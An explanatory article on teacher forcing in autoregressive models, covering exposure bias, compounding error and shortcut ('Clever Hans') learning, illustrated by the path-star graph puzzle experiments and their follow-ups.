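# Teacher forcing and shortcut learning in autoregressive models: how local token correlations can bypass global task structure

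## How teacher forcing works and what it leaves untested

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input before producing the next. The large language models behind today's chatbots work this way. A token can be part of a word, a digit in a sum, or a node in a graph.

Developers train most autoregressive models by teacher forcing. At every position in a training example, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have produced different ones, and has to predict the next. The method is computationally efficient and has worked well for language modelling. But correct earlier tokens can reveal later ones, so a model may fit its training data with a local rule, such as "continue the pattern", without learning the procedure that solves the task. Researchers have looked for this failure in graph puzzles, arithmetic, translation,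 driving and language models, and they disagree about how much of it teacher forcing causes.

### The training objective

Write p for the question and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the tokens of the correct answer r. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole answer into one factor per token (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(r | p) = ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Training tries to make this product large. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

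Loss = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

A correct token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.99, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.10. The earlier tokens used to predict each token come from the training data, which is the "teacher". People use "next-token prediction" to mean both this training objective and the way a trained model generates text. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) attribute much of the confusion in the debate to that double use.

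Take a three-token answer. The question is "Which three consecutive whole numbers add up to 24?" and the correct answer is 7, 8, 9. Suppose a half-trained model has learned that each number in such an answer is one more than the last, but cannot yet work out where to start, so it spreads its first guess evenly over ten numbers. With these invented probabilities, training looks like this:

| Position | Input | Correct token | Probability given to it | Loss |
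|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | 7 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | question, 7 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | question, 7, 8 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The total loss is 2.32, and nearly all of it comes from the first token. The input at position 2 contains the 7, although the model had only a one in ten chance of producing it.

During generation, the model has to produce the first token itself instead of receiving the 7. If it draws 5, its next input is the question followed by 5, and the add-one rule gives 6, then 7. The finished answer, 5, 6, 7, adds up to 18, so it is wrong even though every step after the first followed the rule. The chance of a correct answer is 0.10 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about one in ten.

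### Where the method comes from and why it persists

The term "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser's 1989 paper *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks feed their own activity back in as input, and the paper derived a way to train them while they run. Teacher forcing replaces a unit's actual output with the teacher signal in later computation, whenever such a signal exists. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces the paper's definition. Williams and Zipser described the technique as already in frequent use.

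Teacher forcing remains in use largely because it is fast. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, a mask hides later tokens from each position. The model can therefore predict the next token at every position in one pass over the correct sequence, whereas generation needs a separate step for each token. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call the method the "implicit standard" for transformer language models, both in pretraining and in later training on worked solutions. They contrast it with methods that feed a model's own internal states back in during training. With those methods, n such steps take n + 1 sequential passes, and the computer must store every intermediate result.

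Teacher forcing also keeps the training signal steady. In the worked example, a wrong first guess does not affect the inputs for positions 2 and 3, because the correct 7 is used instead. If a model were trained on its own output early on, much of its training would consist of continuing nonsense.

### The chain-rule defence

Committing to one token at a time does not rule out planning, though critics often object that it does. The usual reply is that, by the chain rule, any distribution over sequences breaks down into next-token probabilities, so for any task some next-token predictor reproduces the correct answers exactly. For the question about 24, that predictor gives 7 a probability of one at the first position, so it has to do the division before it writes anything.

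The defence is sound if the model has enough memory and computation, but it shows only that a good predictor exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that both sides of the debate had largely overlooked the question of whether training finds that predictor.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer that produces a chain of intermediate tokens before its final answer. They proved that, in the worst case, no other way of learning from the same worked answers can succeed with far fewer training examples than teacher forcing. The number of examples that suffices for teacher forcing grows with the number of layers times the number of adjustable weights, times a logarithm that includes the sequence length.

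In the theorem, "teacher forcing" means picking any model in the class that gets every token of every training example right. The proof sets aside the computational problem of finding such a model. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a network that has fitted the easy tokens but cannot get the first one right. It also doesn't cover a network that has fitted every token on too few examples. The required number is large, since layers times weights alone is 120 million for a network with 12 layers and ten million weights. The theorem shows that enough data can suffice for a model that fits it, but leaves open whether the usual training procedure, which adjusts weights a little at a time, will find the right predictor.

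### Exposure bias and compounding error

During training, the model sees only correct prefixes, but during generation it must continue from its own output, which may be wrong. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Because training supplies the correct next input even after a bad prediction, the model gets no practice at recovering from its errors. Scheduled sampling is one attempt to provide that practice by mixing the model's own outputs into the training input.

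Compounding error is a different problem, though the two often occur together. If the model has probability ε of getting each token wrong given a correct prefix, the probability that an answer of L tokens is entirely correct is (1 − ε)ᴸ. With a 1% error rate and 200 tokens, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

Exposure bias does not affect that figure because an exact match fails at the first mistake, so every factor in the product assumes a correct prefix. Behavior after the first mistake matters when scoring gives partial credit or a later step could correct the error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of the second case, in which each past error raises the chance of another. The failure rate at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with no earlier errors and c measures how much earlier errors increase it. With illustrative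 values of q = 1% and c = 0.05, the rate at step 50 is about 11%. The paper presents the model as qualitative and does not fit it to data.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the 87% figure does not describe real systems, because language models write coherent answers many pages long. It says errors cluster in a few key tokens where the text could go several ways, while grammar and context determine the rest. Clustering alone does not make an error-free answer more likely. If ten tokens out of 200 carry all the risk, at 20% each, the average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of an error-free answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, slightly worse than before. The argument depends on its other assumption, that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, so that the average error rate falls with length. That is plausible for prose, but much less so for a long calculation in which each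 step is as risky as the one before.

The compounding-error explanation also depends on the model predicting each step fairly well. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if each step is 99% reliable, a program wrapped around the model could check for mistakes, back up and try again. That program could not recover a plan from a model that never learned to choose the first token. In the example about 24, the answer goes wrong at the first step, from an input that contains no mistakes, so neither exposure bias nor accumulated error causes the failure.

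### Two kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but differs from the rule that defines the task. Some shortcuts use features of the question to predict the answer. In long multiplication, for instance, the first digits of the two factors give a good deal of information about the first digits of the product, and a network can exploit this without learning to multiply. This correlation is a property of the problems, so it exists under any training method.

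Other patterns link earlier parts of the answer to later parts. The add-one rule, for example, predicts 8 from 7 and 9 from 8 without using the 24. A model can use this rule in training only because teacher forcing puts the correct 7 in the input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer, and got the answers wrong when the trainer was away. More data of the same kind does not remove the cheat, because every additional correct answer contains the same pattern.

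Such a rule can be correct. Consecutive numbers do go up by one, and a model that solved the problem properly would follow the rule too. But the rule can still impede learning. Once it accounts for the second and third tokens, they contribute almost nothing more to the loss, and the model has to learn to find the starting number from the first token alone. Here that would probably be enough, because dividing small numbers by three is easy to learn. Learning is harder when the first token depends on a long chain of steps and getting only some of them right doesn't reduce the loss.

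Question-to-answer shortcuts and Clever Hans cheats tend to fail on different examples. In-distribution failures occur on new examples from the same source as the training data, such as other sums of about the same size. Out-of-distribution failures occur on examples that differ systematically, such as much larger sums or a request for consecutive even numbers. A question-to-answer shortcut often passes an in-distribution test, because the correlation still holds there, but fails on longer problems. A Clever Hans cheat can fail even in distribution, because the model isn't given the correct prefix when it answers alone. The difference is a matter of degree, although Bachmann and Nagarajan draw it sharply. For example, leading digits narrow down a product without determining it, so a model that relied on them to multiply would also get some in-distribution problems wrong.

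### Why a low loss can mislead

For a question with one correct answer, the total teacher-forced loss on that answer equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model will produce it when sampling freely. A mean total loss of 0.01 on fresh examples therefore guarantees a success rate of at least 99%. But people usually report the loss per token or the share of tokens predicted correctly, often on the training data.

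Averaging over tokens hides a hard token among easy ones. If the half-trained model is asked for twenty consecutive numbers that add up to 390, it still has to guess the first, but the add-one rule gives the other nineteen. Loss per token falls from 0.77 to 0.12, and the model gets 95% of tokens right under teacher forcing, but its chance of a fully correct answer also falls, from about 10% to about 8%.

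Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for copying bit strings in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If a transformer of a common type copies some endless string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they grow longer. Their experiments compared a run of zeros with the same run with a final 1, using a small model and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings lengthened, the probability of producing the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisier but followed the same trend. The loss is conditioned on the model's own outputs instead of the correct prefix, but this makes no difference for these two strings as long as the model copies the zeros, because the two prefixes are then identical up to the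 last bit.

Training loss is also a flawed measure because a large network can memorise the hard token of every training example. The total loss then goes to zero even though the model has no method for predicting that token, and only testing on new examples can show this.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies compressing text into a model's input, found that 99% token accuracy under teacher forcing did not ensure a correct reconstruction once the model had to continue from its own output. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses teacher forcing only as a first screen for memorised passages. It then has the model generate 20 tokens from the preceding text alone and keeps the passages it reproduces closely.

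The clearest measurements come from model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edited models with correct prefixes and with free generation, keeping the prompt, answer length and scoring rule fixed. On Meta's Llama-3-8b, switching to free generation lowered the score from 0.838 to 0.592 for an editing method called WISE and from 0.412 to 0.036 for another called GRACE. The better methods lost less. The paper's headline drop, from about 96% to 38.5%, also has other causes, chiefly that the models had to determine where to stop. The researchers recommend keeping teacher forcing for training, where it helps stability, but not using it in tests.

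Compounding error, exposure bias and a Clever Hans cheat can each cause a gap of this sort. Telling them apart requires measuring accuracy at each position on new examples, with the correct prefix supplied. If accuracy is high at every position but whole answers still fail, small errors are adding up. If accuracy at the first position is no better than chance, the model never learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle on a small graph, the path-star graph, that makes these two outcomes easy to distinguish.

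## A graph puzzle that teacher-forced models fail

A path-star graph has one start node and several separate paths of equal length leading out from it. The model receives the graph as a list of edges, together with the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one of the paths. It has to write out the path from start to goal. This small example has three paths of four nodes each, counting the start:

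```
         45 → 7 → 83
       ↗
    12 → 31 → 60 → 22   (goal)
       ↘
         9 → 74 → 58
```

The model does not get the drawing. Its input is the nine edges in random order, each with the node nearer the start first, and then the start and the goal:

```
60 22 | 12 9 | 7 83 | 12 45 | 74 58 | 31 60 | 12 31 | 9 74 | 45 7 / 12 22 =
```

The correct answer is 12, 31, 60, 22. The model can copy the 12 from the end of the input, so the first decision comes at 31. From here on, "the first node" means the node right after the start.

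Bachmann and Nagarajan number the nodes of each graph at random from a pool of 100 and shuffle the edges. A model therefore needs a method that works for any numbering, because remembering that 31 once followed 12 won't help it with a new graph.

### Two ways to solve it

One method is to search forward from node 12. Three edges leave it, and nothing about them shows which one is right. A searcher who picks 9 continues through 74 to 58, which is not the goal, then returns to 12 and tries 45, which leads to 7 and 83. The third attempt reaches 22. On a graph with many paths, this method can require following nearly all of them.

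The other method starts at the goal and follows the edges backward. Every node except the start has exactly one edge leading into it, so there is never a choice to make. The edge into 22 comes from 60, the edge into 60 comes from 31, and the edge into 31 comes from the start. Reversing that list of nodes gives the answer. The work does not grow with the number of paths.

The puzzle is difficult because the model has to write the path from the start outwards, so it must finish the backward trace internally before it writes the first node. This makes the puzzle a lookahead task, in which the model must work out later tokens before it can choose an early one correctly. The example needs two lookups, from 22 to 60 and from 60 to 31, while a path of twenty nodes needs eighteen.

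### How the later nodes stop helping

Under teacher forcing, the correct path so far is part of the input at every position. For the example, that leaves the following choices:

| Node to predict | Previous node in the input | Edges that leave it | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 12 | 12 9, 12 45, 12 31 | 3 |
| 60 | 31 | 31 60 | 1 |
| 22 | 60 | 60 22 | 1 |

After the first node, a model can always get each next node by simply finding the edge that leaves the previous node and copying its other end. This is the Clever Hans cheat for this puzzle, and it ignores the goal. Transformers learn such rules easily. They often develop induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

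The cheat matters because it keeps the model from learning to work backward from the goal. Node 60 is one backward lookup from the goal. If the model had to predict 60 without seeing 31, it would have to learn that lookup, and it could then repeat it to get 31. With 31 already in the input, the model can predict 60 from the edge from 31 to 60 and has no reason to look at the goal. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) restate this argument in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* and stress that networks tend to learn simple predictive patterns early. Once such a pattern fits a target, that target provides little further signal for learning anything more complex.

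The model can then learn the task only from its error on the first node. Suppose a model has perfected the cheat on graphs with five paths and guesses the first node at random. Its total loss on new graphs is about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5), all from that one token. Bachmann and Nagarajan call such a token indecipherable because the model can't predict it using the cheat, and the token's own training signal is too weak to learn it from.

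The input still contains everything needed to work out the first node. The training example also contains the intermediate steps, since the rest of the path, read in reverse, is the backward trace. But those steps come after the first node, which they would help predict. Earlier theoretical work had shown that some multi-step tasks are intractable to learn from the final result alone but become learnable when the intermediate steps come before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with their own finding, because here the steps come after the result.

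### Why the first node is hard to learn alone

One token might be too little to learn from because the backward trace can be viewed as a chain of l small operations, where l is roughly the length of the path. At each link, the learner has to find the right operation among a set C of candidates. A candidate might be "find the current node in the edge list and return the token k places before it", with a different candidate for each value of k. Only one value of k gives the node's parent.

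If there are |C| candidates at each of l links, there are |C|ˡ possible chains. Ten candidates per link give 100,000 chains for five links and 10²⁰ for twenty. If the learner had received feedback on each link separately, it could have found the right candidate for one link before moving to the next, needing at most 50 trials for five links.

The first node gives no such feedback. If only the second of the five operations is wrong, it sends the trace to an unrelated node. The remaining operations start from there, and the result is no closer to the correct first node than if all five had been wrong. Every chain but one therefore has about the same loss. Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, but here almost no adjustment does. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

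Bachmann and Nagarajan put this as a proposition: learning from the first node alone takes time on the order of |C|ˡ or more. It rests on two main conditions. The task must require chaining l operations with discrete outputs, and changing any one of them must completely change the tokens that the learner gets feedback on. They also list circumstances in which the conclusion fails:

- The model may have a useful head start, for instance because its earlier training included path-finding with the steps written out.
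- The model may favour chains that repeat a single operation. The search then shrinks from |C|ˡ chains to |C|.
- The path may be very short. With three nodes, the first node is simply the one that precedes the goal.
- The graph may be so small that the model can memorise where the answer sits for every possible ordering of the edges.

The exception for repeated operations weakens the argument for this particular puzzle, since the correct trace uses the same lookup at every link. The proposition also doesn't fix the size of C for a real network, so it took an experiment to find how long a path has to be before training fails. The experiment also suggests that training doesn't always find an available way to avoid the failure. Its smallest graphs had eight edges, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways. The 200,000 training graphs would have covered nearly all of those orderings, yet the models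 still did no better than guessing.

### The experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs for each setting and tested them on new graphs with the same number of paths and path length, so any failure was in-distribution. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. The third model, Mamba, is recurrent and was also trained from scratch. They included it to check that the problem was not specific to transformers.

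The loss covered only the answer, not the edge list. Training generally continued until the models fitted every training answer, including the first node. Training from scratch lasted up to 500 passes over the training set, because some networks start to generalise only long after fitting their data.

In the test, each model wrote the path by itself, and an answer counted only if every node was right. These are the percentages of correct paths:

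| Paths | Nodes per path | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

On graphs with d paths, accuracy was about 1/d, the score a model would get by picking a path at random and following it without error. Accuracy on the first node alone was also about 1/d. The 20-path graphs are a separate case because the models struggled even to fit the training data.

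Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced the chance-level results on small graphs. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an autoregressive model stayed near 20% accuracy on graphs with five paths of five nodes, even though its training loss converged. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), Trainin, Abend and colleagues trained autoregressive models on up to 50 million graphs, 250 times as many as in the original experiment, without repeating any. The models still failed to learn the task when the loss covered only the path, but adding a loss on the edge list let them learn it in most settings. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the original result, at least at any reasonable scale for so small a puzzle.

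### Starting the model on a random path

Chance-level accuracy fits the proposed explanation, but a model that had learned only which nodes neighbour the start could also get the first node right 1/d of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for the cheat directly. They gave each model a new graph, inserted a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as though it were the correct first node, and checked whether the model continued along that path to the end.

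It did so in 95.9% to 100% of cases for all three models on graphs with two, five or ten paths. With five paths, four out of five such starts are on the wrong path, so the models mostly followed paths to a node other than the goal, even though the goal was in their input. On the 20-path graphs, the rate was zero.

This shows that the models had learned the local rule, but they may have learned more. A model that understood the puzzle might also follow the edges after a wrong first node, because no continuation from there leads to the goal. The case for the cheat also depends on the chance-level accuracy on the first node. Together, the two results suggest that the models could follow any path but couldn't work out which one led to the goal.

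### Changing the answer or the training

Whether the cheat causes the failure is a further question. Bachmann and Nagarajan approached it by changing one part of the set-up at a time. The results for GPT-2 Large, in percent, were:

| Paths | Nodes per path | Standard training | Reversed answer | Teacherless training | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
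| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

In the reversed-answer setup, the model still trains by teacher forcing, but the answer runs from the goal back to the start (22, 60, 31, 12). Each node after the first is the only parent of the node listed before it, so there is no fork and no need to look ahead. GPT-2 Large solved every setting. GPT-Mini and Mamba scored at least 96% in every setting except the 20-path graphs, where both scored zero.

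The result rules out some simple explanations, such as the model being unable to read the edge list. It also shows that teacher forcing is harmless when the local rule is the right method. But it is limited evidence about the original task. In the reversed version, the model does one lookup at a time and finds the previous result in its input. In the original, it has to chain all the lookups internally before it writes anything, and a network could be able to do single lookups but not chain them.

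**Teacherless training** keeps the original order but replaces the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the edge list and the query alone. At test time it again receives dummy tokens instead of its own output. Other researchers had proposed this set-up to speed up generation. Here it was meant to make the cheat impossible, since the cheat depends on seeing the previous node.

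In four of the six settings tried, GPT-2 Large went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. The table omits the sixth setting, two paths of ten nodes, where the model scored 98.8%. On graphs with five paths of five nodes, accuracy rose earlier for nodes nearer the goal. This order would be expected if the model first learned to find the goal's parent, then that node's parent, and so on back to the first node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same right-to-left order when they repeated the experiment. A model that works this way must work out the rest of the path and store it internally before it can write the first node correctly.

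However, teacherless training succeeded in only 5 of the 18 combinations of three models and six settings, and scored zero in the other 13. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the model could not fit the training data, probably because without the cheat it had no easy pattern to start from. Four of the five successes came from GPT-2 Large, which was bigger than the others and already trained on text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and earlier training.

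*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats these results as further evidence that teacher forcing is to blame, while noting that teacherless training did not work consistently. That reading seems fair for the settings where it worked, because the same model on the same graphs learned the first node once the correct path was removed from its input. The evidence is weaker for paths of twenty nodes, where no model learned the original order under either kind of training. Theory suggests that a transformer could still represent the solution, because it can combine the identical lookups in parallel, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the path length. It is unclear whether teacherless training would ever find that solution.

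The last change was to delete the rest of the path and train GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. This left no later nodes for the model to predict by a shortcut, but accuracy stayed at chance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got the same result.

Removing the later nodes didn't help the model learn the first one. It should have helped if the first node were easy to learn and the cheat trapped the model in a bad solution. The result instead supports the account in which the first node is hard to learn alone and the later nodes could have made it easier. On this account, the cheat does harm by letting the model predict the later nodes without learning anything that helps with the first.

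### Why this is not compounding error

As in the example about 24, the model goes wrong straight after a correct input, so exposure bias cannot explain the failure.

To test the later nodes, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini on graphs with paths of various lengths, gave it the correct first node at test time, and let it write the rest. Accuracy barely fell, even with paths of 40 nodes. With two paths of that length, the chance of having made no mistake so far declined exponentially along the path, as the compounding-error formula predicts, but it stayed very high because the error rate per node was so low.

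In the main results, GPT-2 Large also did about as well on long paths as on short ones, scoring 48.9% with two five-node paths and 49.2% with two twenty-node paths. If errors were building up, the longer paths would have been harder.

Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the two failures are distinct by describing two models, each with only one of them. The first model guesses the first node and then follows the path perfectly. It is right 1/d of the time at any path length, and would always be right if given the first node. The second has learned the plan but has a small chance of error at each node. With an illustrative 1% error rate, it would get about 96% of five-node paths and 68% of 40-node paths right.

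Backtracking or scheduled sampling might therefore help the second model, but neither would teach the first to choose a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that this kind of failure cannot be repaired after training.

That claim is slightly too strong for this puzzle. The goal is in the input, so a program could check whether the model's path ends there and, if not, sample another. With five paths, this would take five tries on average. But the program would then be choosing the path by brute force, which works only because there are so few paths. If a task had ten five-way forks in a row and the only check came at the end, random choices would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

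### What the experiment leaves open

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof, and that they did not test very large models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. They also expected that some workarounds might solve the puzzle, such as showing the model a picture of the graph or using a model that had already learned path-finding step by step. They claim more broadly that similar failures could occur in new tasks where no such help is available, and that teacher forcing may be less efficient than the alternatives even where it succeeds.

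It is uncertain how far this failure extends beyond the puzzle. They report that teacherless training also helps models learn three-digit addition faster, and they conjecture that stories with planned plot twists pose the same problem, but they do not determine the full range of affected tasks. They say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation.

In a later online *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan responds to readers who had given the puzzle to a current chatbot and seen it succeed. The experiment was meant to test whether next-token training on many demonstrations is guaranteed to teach some future skill that models lack, not to measure what existing models can do. It gives good reason to think there is no such guarantee, since one clear counterexample is enough, even if it is artificial.

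The *FAQ* also acknowledges that the total failure depends on the puzzle's design. The paths must never branch, because only then does the previous node fully determine the next, which is not how natural language works. The paths must also all have the same length. If the training data mixed short and long paths, Nagarajan expects that the model would learn the task, since the short ones would teach it the first lookups. Teacher-forced models can still succeed when the lengths are fixed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports several ways for standard autoregressive models to solve the puzzle, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models succeed on far larger graphs when they have memorised the edges instead of reading them from the input.

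## The same puzzle learned with teacher forcing still in place

Later experiments reproduced the failure on path-star graphs, then found several ways to avoid it while keeping teacher forcing, some of which change only the training data. These results suggest that the Clever Hans cheat only partly explains the failure, which also depends a lot on how the puzzle presents its graphs and whether training includes easier versions of the hard step.

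### Keeping each path in one piece

Arvid Frydenlund repeated the experiment in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, using six-layer transformers and two million training graphs, each with two to five paths of five nodes. Because models had seemed to succeed or fail at random in early trials on modified versions of the task, Frydenlund ran every experiment 11 times with different random seeds. He counted a run as a success if the model got at least 95% of paths entirely correct.

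All 44 runs on the original puzzle failed, as did all 44 that asked for only the first node. All 44 runs with the reversed answer succeeded. Frydenlund concluded that the main question was why the goal isn't enough information to find the first node, and began to change how the input presents the graph.

One change was to shuffle whole paths instead of single edges, which keeps the edges of each path together and in order. For the example graph, the edge list could then look like this:

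```
12 9 | 9 74 | 74 58 | 12 31 | 31 60 | 60 22 | 12 45 | 45 7 | 7 83
```

A second change moved the query (the start and the goal) from the end of the input to the beginning. These are the percentages of successful runs:

| What is shuffled | Position of the query | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single edges | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
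| Whole paths | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Whole paths | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The query's position matters because the mask hides later tokens. If the query comes last, the model has to process every edge before it receives the goal.

The jump from 0% to 100% doesn't require the model to trace a path. When all paths are equally long and their edges stay in order, the first node is always the same distance before the goal. In the list above, 31 is four nodes before 22, and 9 is four nodes before 58. A model can copy the node at that distance, which Frydenlund's second paper calls a trivial solution. The result shows that a teacher-forced model can learn to use the goal when there is an easy way to do so, even though the cheat is still available for the rest of the path. This leaves open whether the model can learn to join scattered edges.

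The second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, includes a fairer control, in which Frydenlund kept the edges of each path in order but interleaved them with edges from other paths, so that no fixed distance gives the answer. All five runs succeeded with two, three or four paths of five nodes, and three of five did with five paths. Success fell quickly on longer paths, to 40% with two paths of nine nodes. So the mask probably causes part of the difficulty. It lets information move only forward through the input, so a model needs one rule for joining two edges that appear in path order and another for two that appear in reverse.

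Memorisation was another obstacle. With node numbers drawn from a pool of 100, even two paths of five nodes allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. This leaves many accidental patterns that predict the right path without using the goal. The 2024 paper added copies of each graph with other goals to counter this. Decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, still never solved the puzzle when single edges were shuffled. But a model with a separate encoder, which reads the whole input without the mask, solved it in 5 of 11 runs on graphs with three paths. Its decoder learned to write the answer with ordinary teacher forcing.

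### How correct answers can hide the steps

The 2025 paper offers a more general explanation. Training on the path-star puzzle supplies the node to predict, the correct path so far, and the list of edges, which together make the cheat possible. Changing any one of these three could make the later nodes useful again, because predicting node 60 by working back from the goal is a subtask of finding the first node.

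Frydenlund calls the problem supervision adulteration, meaning that excess supervision spoils supervision that would otherwise be useful. The remedy is subtask decomposition, a training signal that rewards parts of the solution separately. Removing the cheat is one way to provide this signal, but on this account any other source of easier subtasks should also work, even if the model keeps using the cheat.

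### Five ways to bring the steps back

To test this, Frydenlund trained small decoder-only transformers from scratch on 100 million graphs, generated during training so that the models could not memorise a fixed set. The query came first, and there were only as many node numbers as nodes in the graph. For two paths of five nodes, this limit on node numbers reduces the combinations of labelled graph and goal to 725,760. The edges were again shuffled individually.

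These conditions did not make the puzzle learnable. All 40 runs on the unmodified task failed, and in 39 of them the model predicted the first node at chance and the following nodes perfectly. Five modifications did better. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five, in which a model got more than 95% of whole paths right, with a dash where the paper reports no result:

| Training | 2 paths, 5 nodes | 5 paths, 5 nodes | 2 paths, 7 nodes | 5 paths, 7 nodes | 2 paths, 9 nodes | 2 paths, 12 nodes |
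|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Hiding or replacing answer nodes | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Ranking future nodes | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Split trees | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Intermediate goals | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | – | – |
| Mixed path lengths | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

With five runs per cell, a single run shifts the result by 20 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The models trained on mixed lengths were also tested on mixed lengths, up to the length shown.

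**Hiding or replacing answer nodes** means blanking out some nodes of the correct path in the model's input, or swapping them for random ones. If 31 is hidden, the model has to find 60 by working back from 22. A random replacement also discourages the model from relying on the edge lookup, because following an edge from the wrong node gives the wrong answer. Teacherless training hides the whole path, whereas here part of it stays visible and the model still writes one node at a time. On longer paths, a model might jump forward two or three edges from the last visible node instead of working backward, and it is unclear how much that helps with the first node.

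At each position, the model also has to rank the remaining nodes, giving higher scores to those that will appear earlier. Before it writes anything after the start, it should score node 31 above 60, 60 above 22, and all three above every node on the other paths. For an earlier node with score a and a later one with score b, the added loss is max(0, 1 − (a − b)), which is zero when the earlier node leads by at least one point. Scores of 2.0 for node 31 and 1.4 for node 60 would add 0.4 to the loss.

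The correct path remains in the input, so the model still learns the cheat for the next node. But it must also place 60 and 22 before it has seen 31, which requires part of the backward trace. Ranking did best on long paths, and all five runs succeeded even on three paths of 12 nodes. It is also the only one of the five methods that goes beyond next-token prediction. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested a similar objective on path-star graphs, and only the model trained that way reached perfect accuracy in the hardest setting.

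**Split trees.** The model trains mostly on graphs whose paths can fork and is tested on graphs whose paths don't. Suppose 31 led to both 60 and a dead end, 5, with the goal, 22, still beyond 60. The model has to write out the whole branch with the goal last, so the answer becomes 12, 31, 5, 60, 22. After 31 there are two candidates, and the model must work back from 22 to see that 5 comes before 60, which is a small version of the original choice. The cheat also fails after 5, because no edge leads from 5 to 60. Only a tenth of the training examples were ordinary path-star graphs, yet models that could not learn the puzzle from such graphs alone learned it from this mixture.

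**Intermediate goals.** During training, the query can name any node on the path after the start, and the model still writes the whole path. If the query names 60 instead of 22, the model needs one lookup to find the first node, and if the query names 31, it needs none. During testing, the query always names the last node.

Training mixes path lengths, from two nodes up to the maximum. On the shortest paths, the first node to predict is the goal, and each additional node adds one lookup to the backward trace. Nagarajan had predicted that this mixture would make the puzzle learnable. Varying the number of paths but not their length produced no successful runs, which fits the explanation, because extra paths don't change the length of the backward trace.

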